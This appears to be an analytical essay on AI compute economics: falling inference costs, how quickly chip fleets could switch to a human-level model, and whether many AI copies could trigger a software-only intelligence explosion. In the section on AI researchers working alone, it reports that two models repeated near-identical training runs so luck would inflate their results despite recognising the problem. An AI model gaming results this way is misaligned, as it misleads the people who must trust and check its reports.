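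Gundlach and colleagues found slower declines. They multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest available price per token, and found that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, whose sellers have little room for a markup, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold per year.

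The slowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which found that the price per token at constant capability fell by only about 40 percent per year from January 2025 to July 2026, and did not fall after January 2026. Zhu built a price index from 21,024 posted prices and a scale of model capability fitted to thousands of benchmark scores. The index covers the whole market, whereas Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that is capable enough, which is more relevant to a company deciding how to use its own chips. Zhu's data also did not establish that the price per completed task fell. But Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, and the tasks covered few of the models in Epoch AI's data, so this is not evidence against the 13-fold estimate.

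| Yearly fall in cost | What falls at that rate | Years to parity from 10 times human cost | From 100 times | From 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 5-fold | The same, on a lower estimate | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 3-fold | The part due to better algorithms | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.7-fold | List price per token at constant capability | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

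Only better algorithms and smaller models allow a company's existing fleet to run more copies. Installed chips do not speed up when newer ones get cheaper, and the company gains no capacity when a seller cuts its margin. If these improvements bring a threefold gain per year, a fleet that can run 600 workers at first can run 1,800 after a year and 5,400 after two, before counting any new chips. This would be much more gradual than millions of workers appearing in a week. The algorithmic gain may be larger than threefold, however, if the overall fall in price is really 13-fold.

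### Whether the rate would hold for the hardest tasks

A human-level system would be at the frontier of AI capability, where prices have fallen fastest. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls at a rate of 75-fold per year when a model first reaches that score and 4.7-fold per year two years later. If the rate declines steadily between those points, a hundredfold reduction takes about a year and a half. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of achieving the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold per year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold per year.

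Part of this early fall in price may come from competition more than from cheaper computation. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. A developer that runs its own model on its own chips never pays that premium, so its costs would fall more slowly than the price customers pay.

Progress on hard problems can also be irregular. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that the cost of FrontierMath results changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. An average rate of progress is little help in predicting how long such a flat period will last.

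A more basic problem is that all these estimates come from benchmarks, where small distilled models do disproportionately well. Epoch AI notes that such models seem more brittle in general, and that models below a certain size probably can't be capable general agents. Ruiloba Portilla cites research in which models below a critical size never learned rare and complex tasks, however much data they had, because common tasks took up their limited capacity. Since a person's job includes many rare tasks, a cheap model might match the first human-level system's benchmark scores long before it could do the same work.

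Test questions can also leak into the training data. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of this, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in prices was much smaller under two of the three statistical methods. As a reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article, a business also pays for failed attempts, checking and the person who approves the result, and those costs probably fall more slowly than token prices.

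For these reasons, 1.8 years seems optimistic for the full range of human work, though it may be about right for programming and mathematics. Three or four years would fit the evidence as well.

### Whether the system could make itself cheaper

Some people expect the first human-level system to stay expensive to run for only days. They agree that it may be clumsy and use huge amounts of computation. But a clumsy system has obvious waste, and one as capable as a good AI researcher could find it. Some improvements require a new training run, which takes weeks or months. Others change only the software around the model, such as how it divides up a task or when it gives up on an approach, and the system could test those within hours.

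AI companies already employ very good researchers who can make both kinds of improvement, yet costs have not collapsed within days. One more expert of the same quality would speed up progress only slightly. Six hundred or 20,000 would make more difference, but running them would take up the entire fleet, leaving no chips for the experiments needed to find out which ideas work. A severalfold drop in cost within weeks seems quite possible, since nobody will have optimised the first version, but a hundredfold drop from software changes alone would be surprising.

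Distillation could reduce the running cost more, though it requires some training. Ord describes how DeepMind used it in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. The program used its neural network thousands of times per move to search ahead, which made it much stronger but required much more compute. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it could play nearly as well without searching, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days, the program was rated 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

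A developer could try the same with a human-level system. Ord was unsure this would work with language models. A game of Go has a clear winner, but the process might stall quickly in fields where good work is hard to tell from bad. Ruiloba Portilla found the conditions in place because reasoning had become cheap to produce, but he could not observe whether any company was doing it.

If it does work, the period when the system is expensive to run might take place entirely inside the company. The developer would have no strong reason to sell a system that cost more than human labour, and could use the chips to produce training data instead. Outsiders would first see the distilled version, which would already be cheap enough to run across the whole fleet. Ord warns that policymakers would then get less notice and the shock to the world would be more abrupt, whereas expensive inference would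 otherwise have the opposite effect.

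## How quickly a busy fleet could be moved to a new model

Most installed AI chips are already in use, and for much of 2026 customers wanted more computing power than they could get. The developer of a human-level model would therefore have to take chips away from other work. How fast it could do so depends partly on engineering and partly on who is paying for the chips now.

### Demand and shortage in 2026

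In May 2026, Epoch AI compared its estimate of how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could generate with signs of demand. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens per second and all providers together about 5 billion, probably counting tokens read as well as tokens generated. Both figures had been growing about tenfold per year, compared with 3.4-fold for capacity.

The chips sold by the end of 2025 could still have handled all this traffic with a trillion-parameter model if prompts were short or medium-length. Demand from agents is harder to meet. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it that heavily, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the Blackwell chips could generate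 500 million per second.

Epoch AI did not know the sizes of the models used for these tokens. If much of the growth came from small models, tenfold growth in tokens would mean much less than tenfold growth in computation, and the shortage would be growing more slowly than it appears from the two rates.

Rental prices are better evidence because they show what people paid. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although the chip dates from 2022 (SemiAnalysis, *The Great GPU Shortage*). Chips to rent without a contract had sold out. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates by 17 to 21 percent from October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). By mid-October, H100s were renting for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised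 price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*).

Some GPU rental prices fell in November. SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its hourly price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, according to a Chinese news report, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). Contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips also fell by 10 percent that month, the first monthly drop for most contracts, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (凤凰网, 2026).

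SemiAnalysis attributes the drop to new supply rather than weaker demand. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that only clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower connections had become cheaper, while rents for large, fast clusters were still rising sharply. Musk has chips to rent out, so he has an interest in saying this, but he was also trying to rent GB300s to run SpaceX's Grok models. Although the shortage had eased, chips were still expensive. SpaceX was offering the returned H200s at about $5 an hour, almost three times the contract price a year earlier for an H100, which has the same processing power.

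Some chips are idle because data centers lack the power to run them. Amazon has put some of its GB300 racks in warehouses for this reason, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), which also reports that Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of the racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion worth a month after that. If a rack costs about $4 million, $3 billion buys roughly 135,000 H100e, about half of a data center like Colossus 1.

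These chips are the closest thing to an overhang in the everyday sense, but a new model could not use them until somebody connected them, which could take years. Morgan Stanley expects that by 2028 American data centers will lack about a third of the power needed to run the chips sold, according to 卜 in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*. The same article describes how replacing old chips in working data centers with newer ones that do more computation per watt could partly get around the shortage.

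### The steps of a switch

Copying the model is the quickest step. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 is a 500-gigabyte file, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in 40 seconds. Each rack that has the file can pass it on to another, so if every link ran at that speed, the number of racks with a copy would double every 40 seconds. All 48,000 Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 would have the file after sixteen doublings, or about 11 minutes. A model 100 times larger would take about 18 hours. A careful company would probably spend longer protecting the file from theft than copying it.

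The model also has to fit into each kind of chip's memory. A typical server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the 500-gigabyte model leaves 140 gigabytes for key-value caches, enough for about 30 agents with 128,000-token contexts. A model five times as large, at 2.5 terabytes, fits easily into a GB200 rack. But it would take up four H100 servers, with slower connections between them and almost no room for caches. A developer with a much larger model would probably leave its oldest chips running older models, so a count of H100e would overstate how much of the fleet could switch.

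The fleet then needs software that runs the new model efficiently. If the new model has the same design as the old one, the existing software needs little change. A new design needs new low-level code for each family of chips, and Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Writing that code could plausibly take weeks. But developers that use reinforcement learning already have fast software for at least one kind of chip by the end of training.

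The best public example of a large fleet changing models is Anthropic's takeover of Colossus 1, the SpaceX data center. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would get more than 220,000 Nvidia chips there "within the month". The same day, it doubled some usage limits and ended the peak-hour restriction for individual subscribers to Claude Code, its programming agent. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by June 1. If so, the equivalent of about 276,000 H100 chips went from one company's models to a competitor's in under four weeks.

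Anthropic's move onto SpaceX's Colossus 1 was a fairly easy case. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk saying that SpaceX had already moved its training elsewhere, and Claude already ran on Nvidia chips. Colossus 1 contains several types of chip, which Tom's Hardware suggests made it awkward for training. That matters less for inference, because each instance of a model needs only a small group of chips and the groups do not have to work in step. However, Anthropic had to set up its networks and security in somebody else's building. A developer that loads a new model onto chips it already uses can skip that work, so the technical part of the switch should take less than four weeks.

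Testing can take much longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Since then, releases have become more frequent. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so it was routinely loading a new model onto its serving chips about every two months. The gaps between releases don't measure testing time, because a company can test one model while it trains the next.

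Developers usually release a model in stages, sending it a small part of the traffic, watching for faults and then increasing its share. Moving people off the old model can be the slowest part. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT immediately, then brought it back for paying users within days because so many users complained. Businesses that have built products on a model need time to test its replacement, and Anthropic's policy has been to give them at least 60 days' notice before it retires one.

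A developer would not have to wait for all of this, because the old model can keep running on part of the fleet. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, everyday users would move to smaller models about as good as the ones they had before, and the largest models would go to the most valuable uses, such as programming. Moving everyday users to smaller models would free chips without anyone losing access.

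### Why a shortage would not stop the switch

A shortage might seem to protect the existing uses, since somebody is already paying for every working chip. But it only raises the price that a new use has to beat. Let h be the number of human hours of work that the new model does in one H100e-hour, w the hourly price of that work, and r what the H100e earns per hour now. The new model is worth more than the old use if

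h × w > r

This assumes that buyers pay as much for the model's work as for a person's. The earlier estimate for Anthropic was 1 to 11 million workers on 1.67 million H100e. If each worker does the equivalent of an eight-hour day, h is between 0.2 and 2.2. The table gives the value of the work per H100e-hour, using the $120 rate for a software engineer and an assumed $30 for ordinary office work.

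| Work that the model does | Value if h is 0.2 | Value if h is 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Office work at $30 an hour | $6 | $66 |
| Software engineering at $120 an hour | $24 | $264 |
| Software engineering with 100 times as much inference per task | $0.24 | $2.64 |

The October rent of $2.74 an hour for an H100 is one measure of r, but a developer's own chips may earn more than that. In May 2026, Anthropic was reportedly taking in almost $45 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is $3 to $4 per H100e-hour across a fleet of 1.19 to 1.67 million H100e. If only half of the fleet served customers, that half earned about $6 to $9 per H100e-hour.

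For software engineering, the new model would earn 3 to 29 times even the $9 figure. For office work, the low estimate is no better than what the chips already earn. A system that needed 100 times as much inference per task would earn less from the chips than almost any existing customer pays for them. Scarcity therefore protects against a human-level system mainly when that system is very expensive to run.

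The copies would also drive down the price of whatever work they did. If h is 0.2, the price of engineering could fall from $120 to $45 an hour before a chip earned more by serving the old model at $9 an hour. If h is 2.2, it could fall to about $4. The developer would keep moving chips to the new model until moving another would no longer raise its earnings. It might move nearly the whole fleet if the new model were productive, but only as many chips as the best-paid work could keep busy if it were less so.

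Something like this has already happened with today's models. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX made more than half its money by renting computing power to these two competitors, while Musk set aside internal projects such as the image and video generator Grok Imagine. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). That would be about $6.20 per H100e-hour if it covered only Colossus 1, but it seems to cover part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 as well. A price near $6 makes sense for a company whose serving chips earn $6 to $9 an hour. SpaceX also had technical reasons to give up the site, so the price was probably not its only reason.

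A new model may also change which chips people want. The investor Tunguz found that Nvidia's B200 rented for $0.28 an hour more than the older H200 in November 2025. After GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February, the gap grew to $1.80 an hour. Tunguz takes this as a sign that new models make old chips lose value. A single coincidence in timing is weak evidence, but the wider price gap is consistent with the memory calculation above.

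### What would slow the switch

A developer could start using a new model internally within days. No outside customer has a claim on its research and training chips, so it could load the model onto them as soon as training ended and use it for its own projects, though it would have to delay some experiments. It could also borrow serving chips at night. Anthropic has encouraged customers to use Claude outside peak hours, which suggests that some of its chips have spare capacity then.

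Contracts would barely affect this internal use, but they would make it harder to expand beyond the existing fleet. For most of 2026, AI labs and large cloud companies took almost all new capacity on contracts of up to five years, according to 凤凰网. By early December a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s, but the reservation could start no earlier than February 2027. Those chips are equivalent to about 50,000 H100e, or 3 percent of Anthropic's known fleet in mid-2026.

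SpaceX is an exception because it rents out its chips mostly on short contracts. Shaw (2026), in *Elon Musk Spacex Google Computing Deal*, describes its rentals to Anthropic and Google as 90-day arrangements. If that is right, a developer with a better model could bid for a large block of chips within a few months, though it could also lose chips it was counting on. SpaceX is also a competitor, and although it has rented to companies that were ahead of it in an ordinary commercial race, it might refuse at any price to rent to one that had just finished a human-level model.

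Adoption across the economy would probably take much longer, because employers have to decide what to hand over to the model, give it access to their systems and check its work. The accounting firm PwC, for example, planned to introduce Claude to its US teams first, then expand towards a workforce of hundreds of thousands, and to train and certify 30,000 staff. Anthropic also says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region, so they may be unable to use spare chips elsewhere. A human-level model could speed up its own introduction by doing some of the work, but it couldn't sign contracts or change the law. In the first months, the developer might have far more copies available than outside customers were ready to use, which would give it even more reason to use them itself.

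Safety reviews are the main constraint that could delay internal use as well as release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a system in which a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by the company's staff, and another before release. The first review matters more here because a check only before release would let the company run any number of copies internally. But OpenAI set this rule for itself, and the company would be under the most pressure to hurry when a competitor was close behind.

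In the same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would delay the use of the copies that could otherwise begin soonest, but it would not shrink the fleet overhang. If capacity kept growing 3.4-fold per year, the fleet could run 22 to 35 percent more copies by the end of the wait. However, outside evaluators and governments would have two or three months to examine the model before large numbers of copies began work on its successor.

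## What many copies would do to the speed of AI research

Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's chips, 7 million workers, is about 0.2 percent of the world's labour force. Spread over the whole economy, that many extra workers would make little difference. But the leading AI companies together employ only about 10,000 people, and not all of them do research. If a company with a fleet that size used 1 percent of it for its own research, it would gain 70,000 workers, about seven times the staff of all the leading companies combined. Unless a rule imposed a waiting period, these workers could start as soon as training ended.

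AI research also differs from other work, such as accounting, in that its results change the workforce. Seventy thousand extra AI researchers might find ways to run more copies on the same chips, or to make each copy better at research.

### The feedback loop

If the copies find a way to run their own model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies to look for the next improvement. If each improvement takes less time to find than the last, progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. Researchers call this a software-only intelligence explosion.

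Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the loop as an equation. Let A be the quality of a company's algorithms, K the compute it uses for experiments and L its research labour. Then

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F combines compute and labour into total research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent φ describes how the difficulty of research changes. If it is below 1, each doubling of A takes more effort than the one before.

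Once a human-level model exists, research labour consists of the human staff, H, plus the copies:

L = H + A × M ÷ c

Here M is the compute for running models and c is the compute one copy needs at the start. Better algorithms raise A, which adds copies, and the added copies improve the algorithms further.

Suppose, for example, that effort depends only on the number of copies, not on experiments, and that λ is 0.6. Doubling A doubles the copies, which multiplies the effective effort by 2^0.6, or 1.52. If φ is 0.5, the next doubling of A takes 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as much effort as the last, so it arrives 7 percent sooner. If φ is 0.3, the next doubling takes 1.62 times as much effort and arrives 7 percent later. Progress accelerates when φ + λ is greater than 1, and fairly small differences in these two numbers determine whether it does. Whitfill and Wu cite an earlier analysis that found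 a sum above 1 possible, though the evidence was mixed and came from different fields.

### Experiments compete for the same chips

The main objection to this picture is that research takes experiments as well as ideas. AI researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a change to a model will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. A company with a large fleet could have 100 times as many researchers within days of finishing a human-level model, but it could not increase the number of experiments it runs by the same factor.

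How much extra copies would speed up AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experiment compute. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without more of the other. When σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

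With equal weights on the two inputs, the usual formula is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is exactly 1, F is the square root of K × L. Equal weights are a reasonable simplification, since OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If K, L and F all start at 1, the formula gives the following results:

| Elasticity, σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Same, with twice the experiment compute | Limit with unlimited researchers and no extra compute |
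|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 37 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | None |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.7, a hundredfold increase in researchers raises research effort 3.7-fold, and adding more researchers can't raise it past five times its original level. After that hundredfold increase, doubling the compute for experiments helps more than adding a million researchers. The installed fleet could also run these experiments, a use that a count of copies leaves out. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, so it could have roughly doubled its research compute by cutting them off. The serving chips would suit many experiments, because small training runs don't need one enormous cluster and reinforcement learning consists largely of inference.

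If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware becomes much harder. Effort can rise only to a ceiling, so progress keeps accelerating only if φ is above 1. That would mean AI research gets easier as it advances, and a fixed human staff could have produced an explosion without any AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

### What is known about the elasticity

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, but that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. One estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which Epoch AI considered low enough for a software-only explosion to fizzle out. However, manufacturing is not much like AI research, and such a low value is hard to reconcile with the history of AI.

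Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-million-fold, and the number of people doing frontier research has grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If σ had been 0.7 throughout and companies now spend about equally on compute and people, the formula implies that an efficient laboratory in 2012 would have spent 98 or 99 percent of its research budget on compute. Laboratories in 2012 actually spent far more on people than on compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom that year, was trained on two graphics cards.

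Whitfill and Wu tested the relationship more formally with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how much each company's ratio of compute to staff rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate of σ, based on 27 yearly observations, was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. The cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages because the models have grown so much. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without more large experiments. The need for larger experiments would also explain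 away the history since 2012, since a hundred million times more compute does not allow a hundred million times more experiments if each one has to be much larger.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio of one third came from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, but it does not fit Epoch AI's breakdown for the same year, in which final training runs took the smaller share. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is little reason to think it did.

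### Whether small experiments are enough

The two versions differ on whether discoveries made on small models carry over to large ones, which Josephson, in a guest article for Epoch AI, calls a key crux of the debate. If a run one thousandth the size of a full training run reliably predicts the full run's results, the compute for one full run is enough for a thousand experiments. Human researchers would benefit too, so this would not by itself make progress accelerate. The loop would get stronger if the copies were better than people at predicting results on large models from results on small ones, and kept improving at it.

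In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. Over the whole period, better text made training 12 times more efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than a run of 10^26, so the experiments would have missed any recipe change that helps only large models. Still, the result suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress is work on data. Copies could filter text and write many new training problems, but they would still need some experiments to find out which data helped.

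Besides experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data, training compute, the compute to run the AI researchers, and human labour for the parts of research that AI cannot do as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the human labour bottleneck by treating research as a range of tasks that complement each other, some of which only people can do. In this model, making today's AI more efficient to run adds workers only to tasks that it can already do, and soon stops helping much, whereas making it more capable reduces the number of tasks left for people.

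By definition, a human-level model removes the bottleneck of human labor, at least for work done at a computer. If human labor had been the main constraint, research would speed up abruptly when the model arrived. Experiments would still slow it down, however, and the paper leaves the compute they require for later research.

### How AI 2027 divided a company's chips

AI 2027's compute forecast, written by Romeo Dean in April 2025, shows how these limits might affect a company's decisions. Dean projected that the leading company would have about 15 million H100e by the last quarter of 2027 and would be racing to automate its research. The chip numbers below are each share multiplied by that total.

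| Use | Share in 2024 | Share in late 2027 | H100e in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 0.9 million |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% | 5.3 million |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% | 3.3 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 20% | 3.0 million |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% | 2.0 million |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% | 0.6 million |

According to the forecast's summary, the 6 percent could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. The detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, which is about 32 times human speed by the same measure. The table's figures equal the output of about 19 million people thinking without a break, and the summary's figures equal about 2.6 times that.

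Dean kept the share of compute used to run AI researchers at 6 percent because a larger share would provide plenty of research labour but leave too little compute for experiments. So even in a scenario of extremely fast progress, the company uses almost six times as many chips for experiments as for running researchers. Such a company would not use its whole fleet to run AI researchers, even if it could.

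Several of the forecast's inputs are now out of date. The chip stock has grown slightly faster than Dean expected. The forecast was 18 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025 and 40 million by the end of 2026. About 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, and on the recent trend the total would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. But training runs have been far smaller than forecast. In the forecast, the leading company finishes a run of 4 × 10^27 operations by February 2026, which is eight times the size of Grok 4's and more than 40 times the size of the runs that produced most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

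Smaller training runs usually produce smaller models, which take less compute to run. Dean assumed 10 trillion parameters for early 2027, while under the Chinchilla rule a run of 10^26 operations would suit a model with about 0.9 trillion. He gave each copy a context of only 20,000 tokens, much too short for today's coding agents, but he allowed about 25 gigabytes of memory for it, which is probably more than it needs, since Kimi K2.6 stores 128,000 tokens in 4.5 gigabytes. On balance, the same chips could probably run more copies than he estimated if a human-level model is not much larger than today's best.

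His starting share for experiments (5 or 6 percent in 2025 and 2026) was probably also too low, judging by OpenAI's split, although he counted training data separately.

### Fast copies and many copies

The owner of a fleet can choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. AI 2027 works out two extremes for a set of specialised chips with the processing power of 100,000 H100s. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The fast copies are 30 times quicker, but the chips produce only a fifteenth as many tokens in total, because fewer copies share each read of the model's weights from memory.

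A company might still prefer faster copies to more copies because a lot of research has to happen in order. A mathematician cannot prove the second half of a theorem before knowing what the first half established, even with a hundred colleagues. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, the exponent λ accounts for this loss. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make only ten times as much progress, while researchers who work a hundred times faster make a hundred times as much, as long as nothing else holds them up.

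Large numbers of copies also have to work together. Epoch AI argues that research depends on "parallelization technology", meaning methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and putting the results together, as in Anthropic's teams of AI agents. These methods have usually improved fast enough that research was limited more by the supply of researchers and equipment. But the methods might not keep up if a company's research workforce grew a hundredfold in a week. A fleet overhang would therefore be less useful at first than one would expect from the number of copies, and become more useful once the copies had learned to work as an organisation.

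Fast thinking does not make a training run finish sooner. If half the time on a project goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, thinking 50 times faster only cuts the total to 51 percent of the original time. The company could shorten the wait, up to a point, by putting more chips on each experiment, but then it could run fewer experiments at once. The copies could also work on something else while they waited, though the project would still take as long.

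### How much AI already speeds up research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also measures Claude's share of the work, not a change in speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast, though Claude presumably helps with much of the rest too.

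For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, training compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

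The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. The group, which includes several of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario, puts this five months ahead of that scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent in the group's most aggressive forecast. All of the forecasters now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its AI ones.

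A speed-up of this size is also evidence about the elasticity of substitution, σ, because in the equal-weights example extra labour alone can raise research effort 1.7-fold only if σ is above about 0.43. If σ is 0.7, that increase takes 3.4 times as much research labour. Davidson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. He argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour, with no matching acceleration in compute, rules out the strictest bottleneck views but not a bottleneck that appears later, which he had always thought more plausible.

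Davidson has changed his view more on how soon AI will automate research than on what happens afterwards. A moderate gain in capability produced more extra research labour than he expected, but he thinks the feedback loop could still be too weak to sustain the acceleration. Even then, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, which he thinks the world could not handle. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

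All of this assumes that AI caused the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's collection of posts that began in 2024, points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when AI agents were not good enough to be the cause. That jump coincided with the first models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's jump came in late 2025 and looks much the same, so it might be the same improvement arriving a year later. If so, we can learn little from the 1.7 figure about what happens when a company adds AI researchers. METR's attribution deserves to be taken seriously because METR had access to internal evidence, but the redactions make it hard to tell how well it answers this objection.

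### Tests of AI researchers working alone

A fleet of AI researchers would have to do more than assist human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could make a discovery by themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. Their work was compared with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

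Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's small gain seems to have come from methods it already knew. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make their results look better, although their transcripts show that they recognised the problem. Two newer models that had probably read the human paper did better but did not fully match the human method. This suggests that the models had trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

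*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked for six days, with thousands of dollars of compute, on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

The tests covered only three research problems, and newer models would probably do better. The results are compatible with METR's finding, because a model that cannot run a project can still save a researcher weeks of programming. But a large fleet running copies of the tested models would have used scarce compute on weak experiments, and people would then have had to check the inflated write-ups.

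### A faster fall in pretraining loss

Another possible sign of acceleration is a faster fall in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, fell by 2 percent per year before February 2026 and 14 percent per year after.

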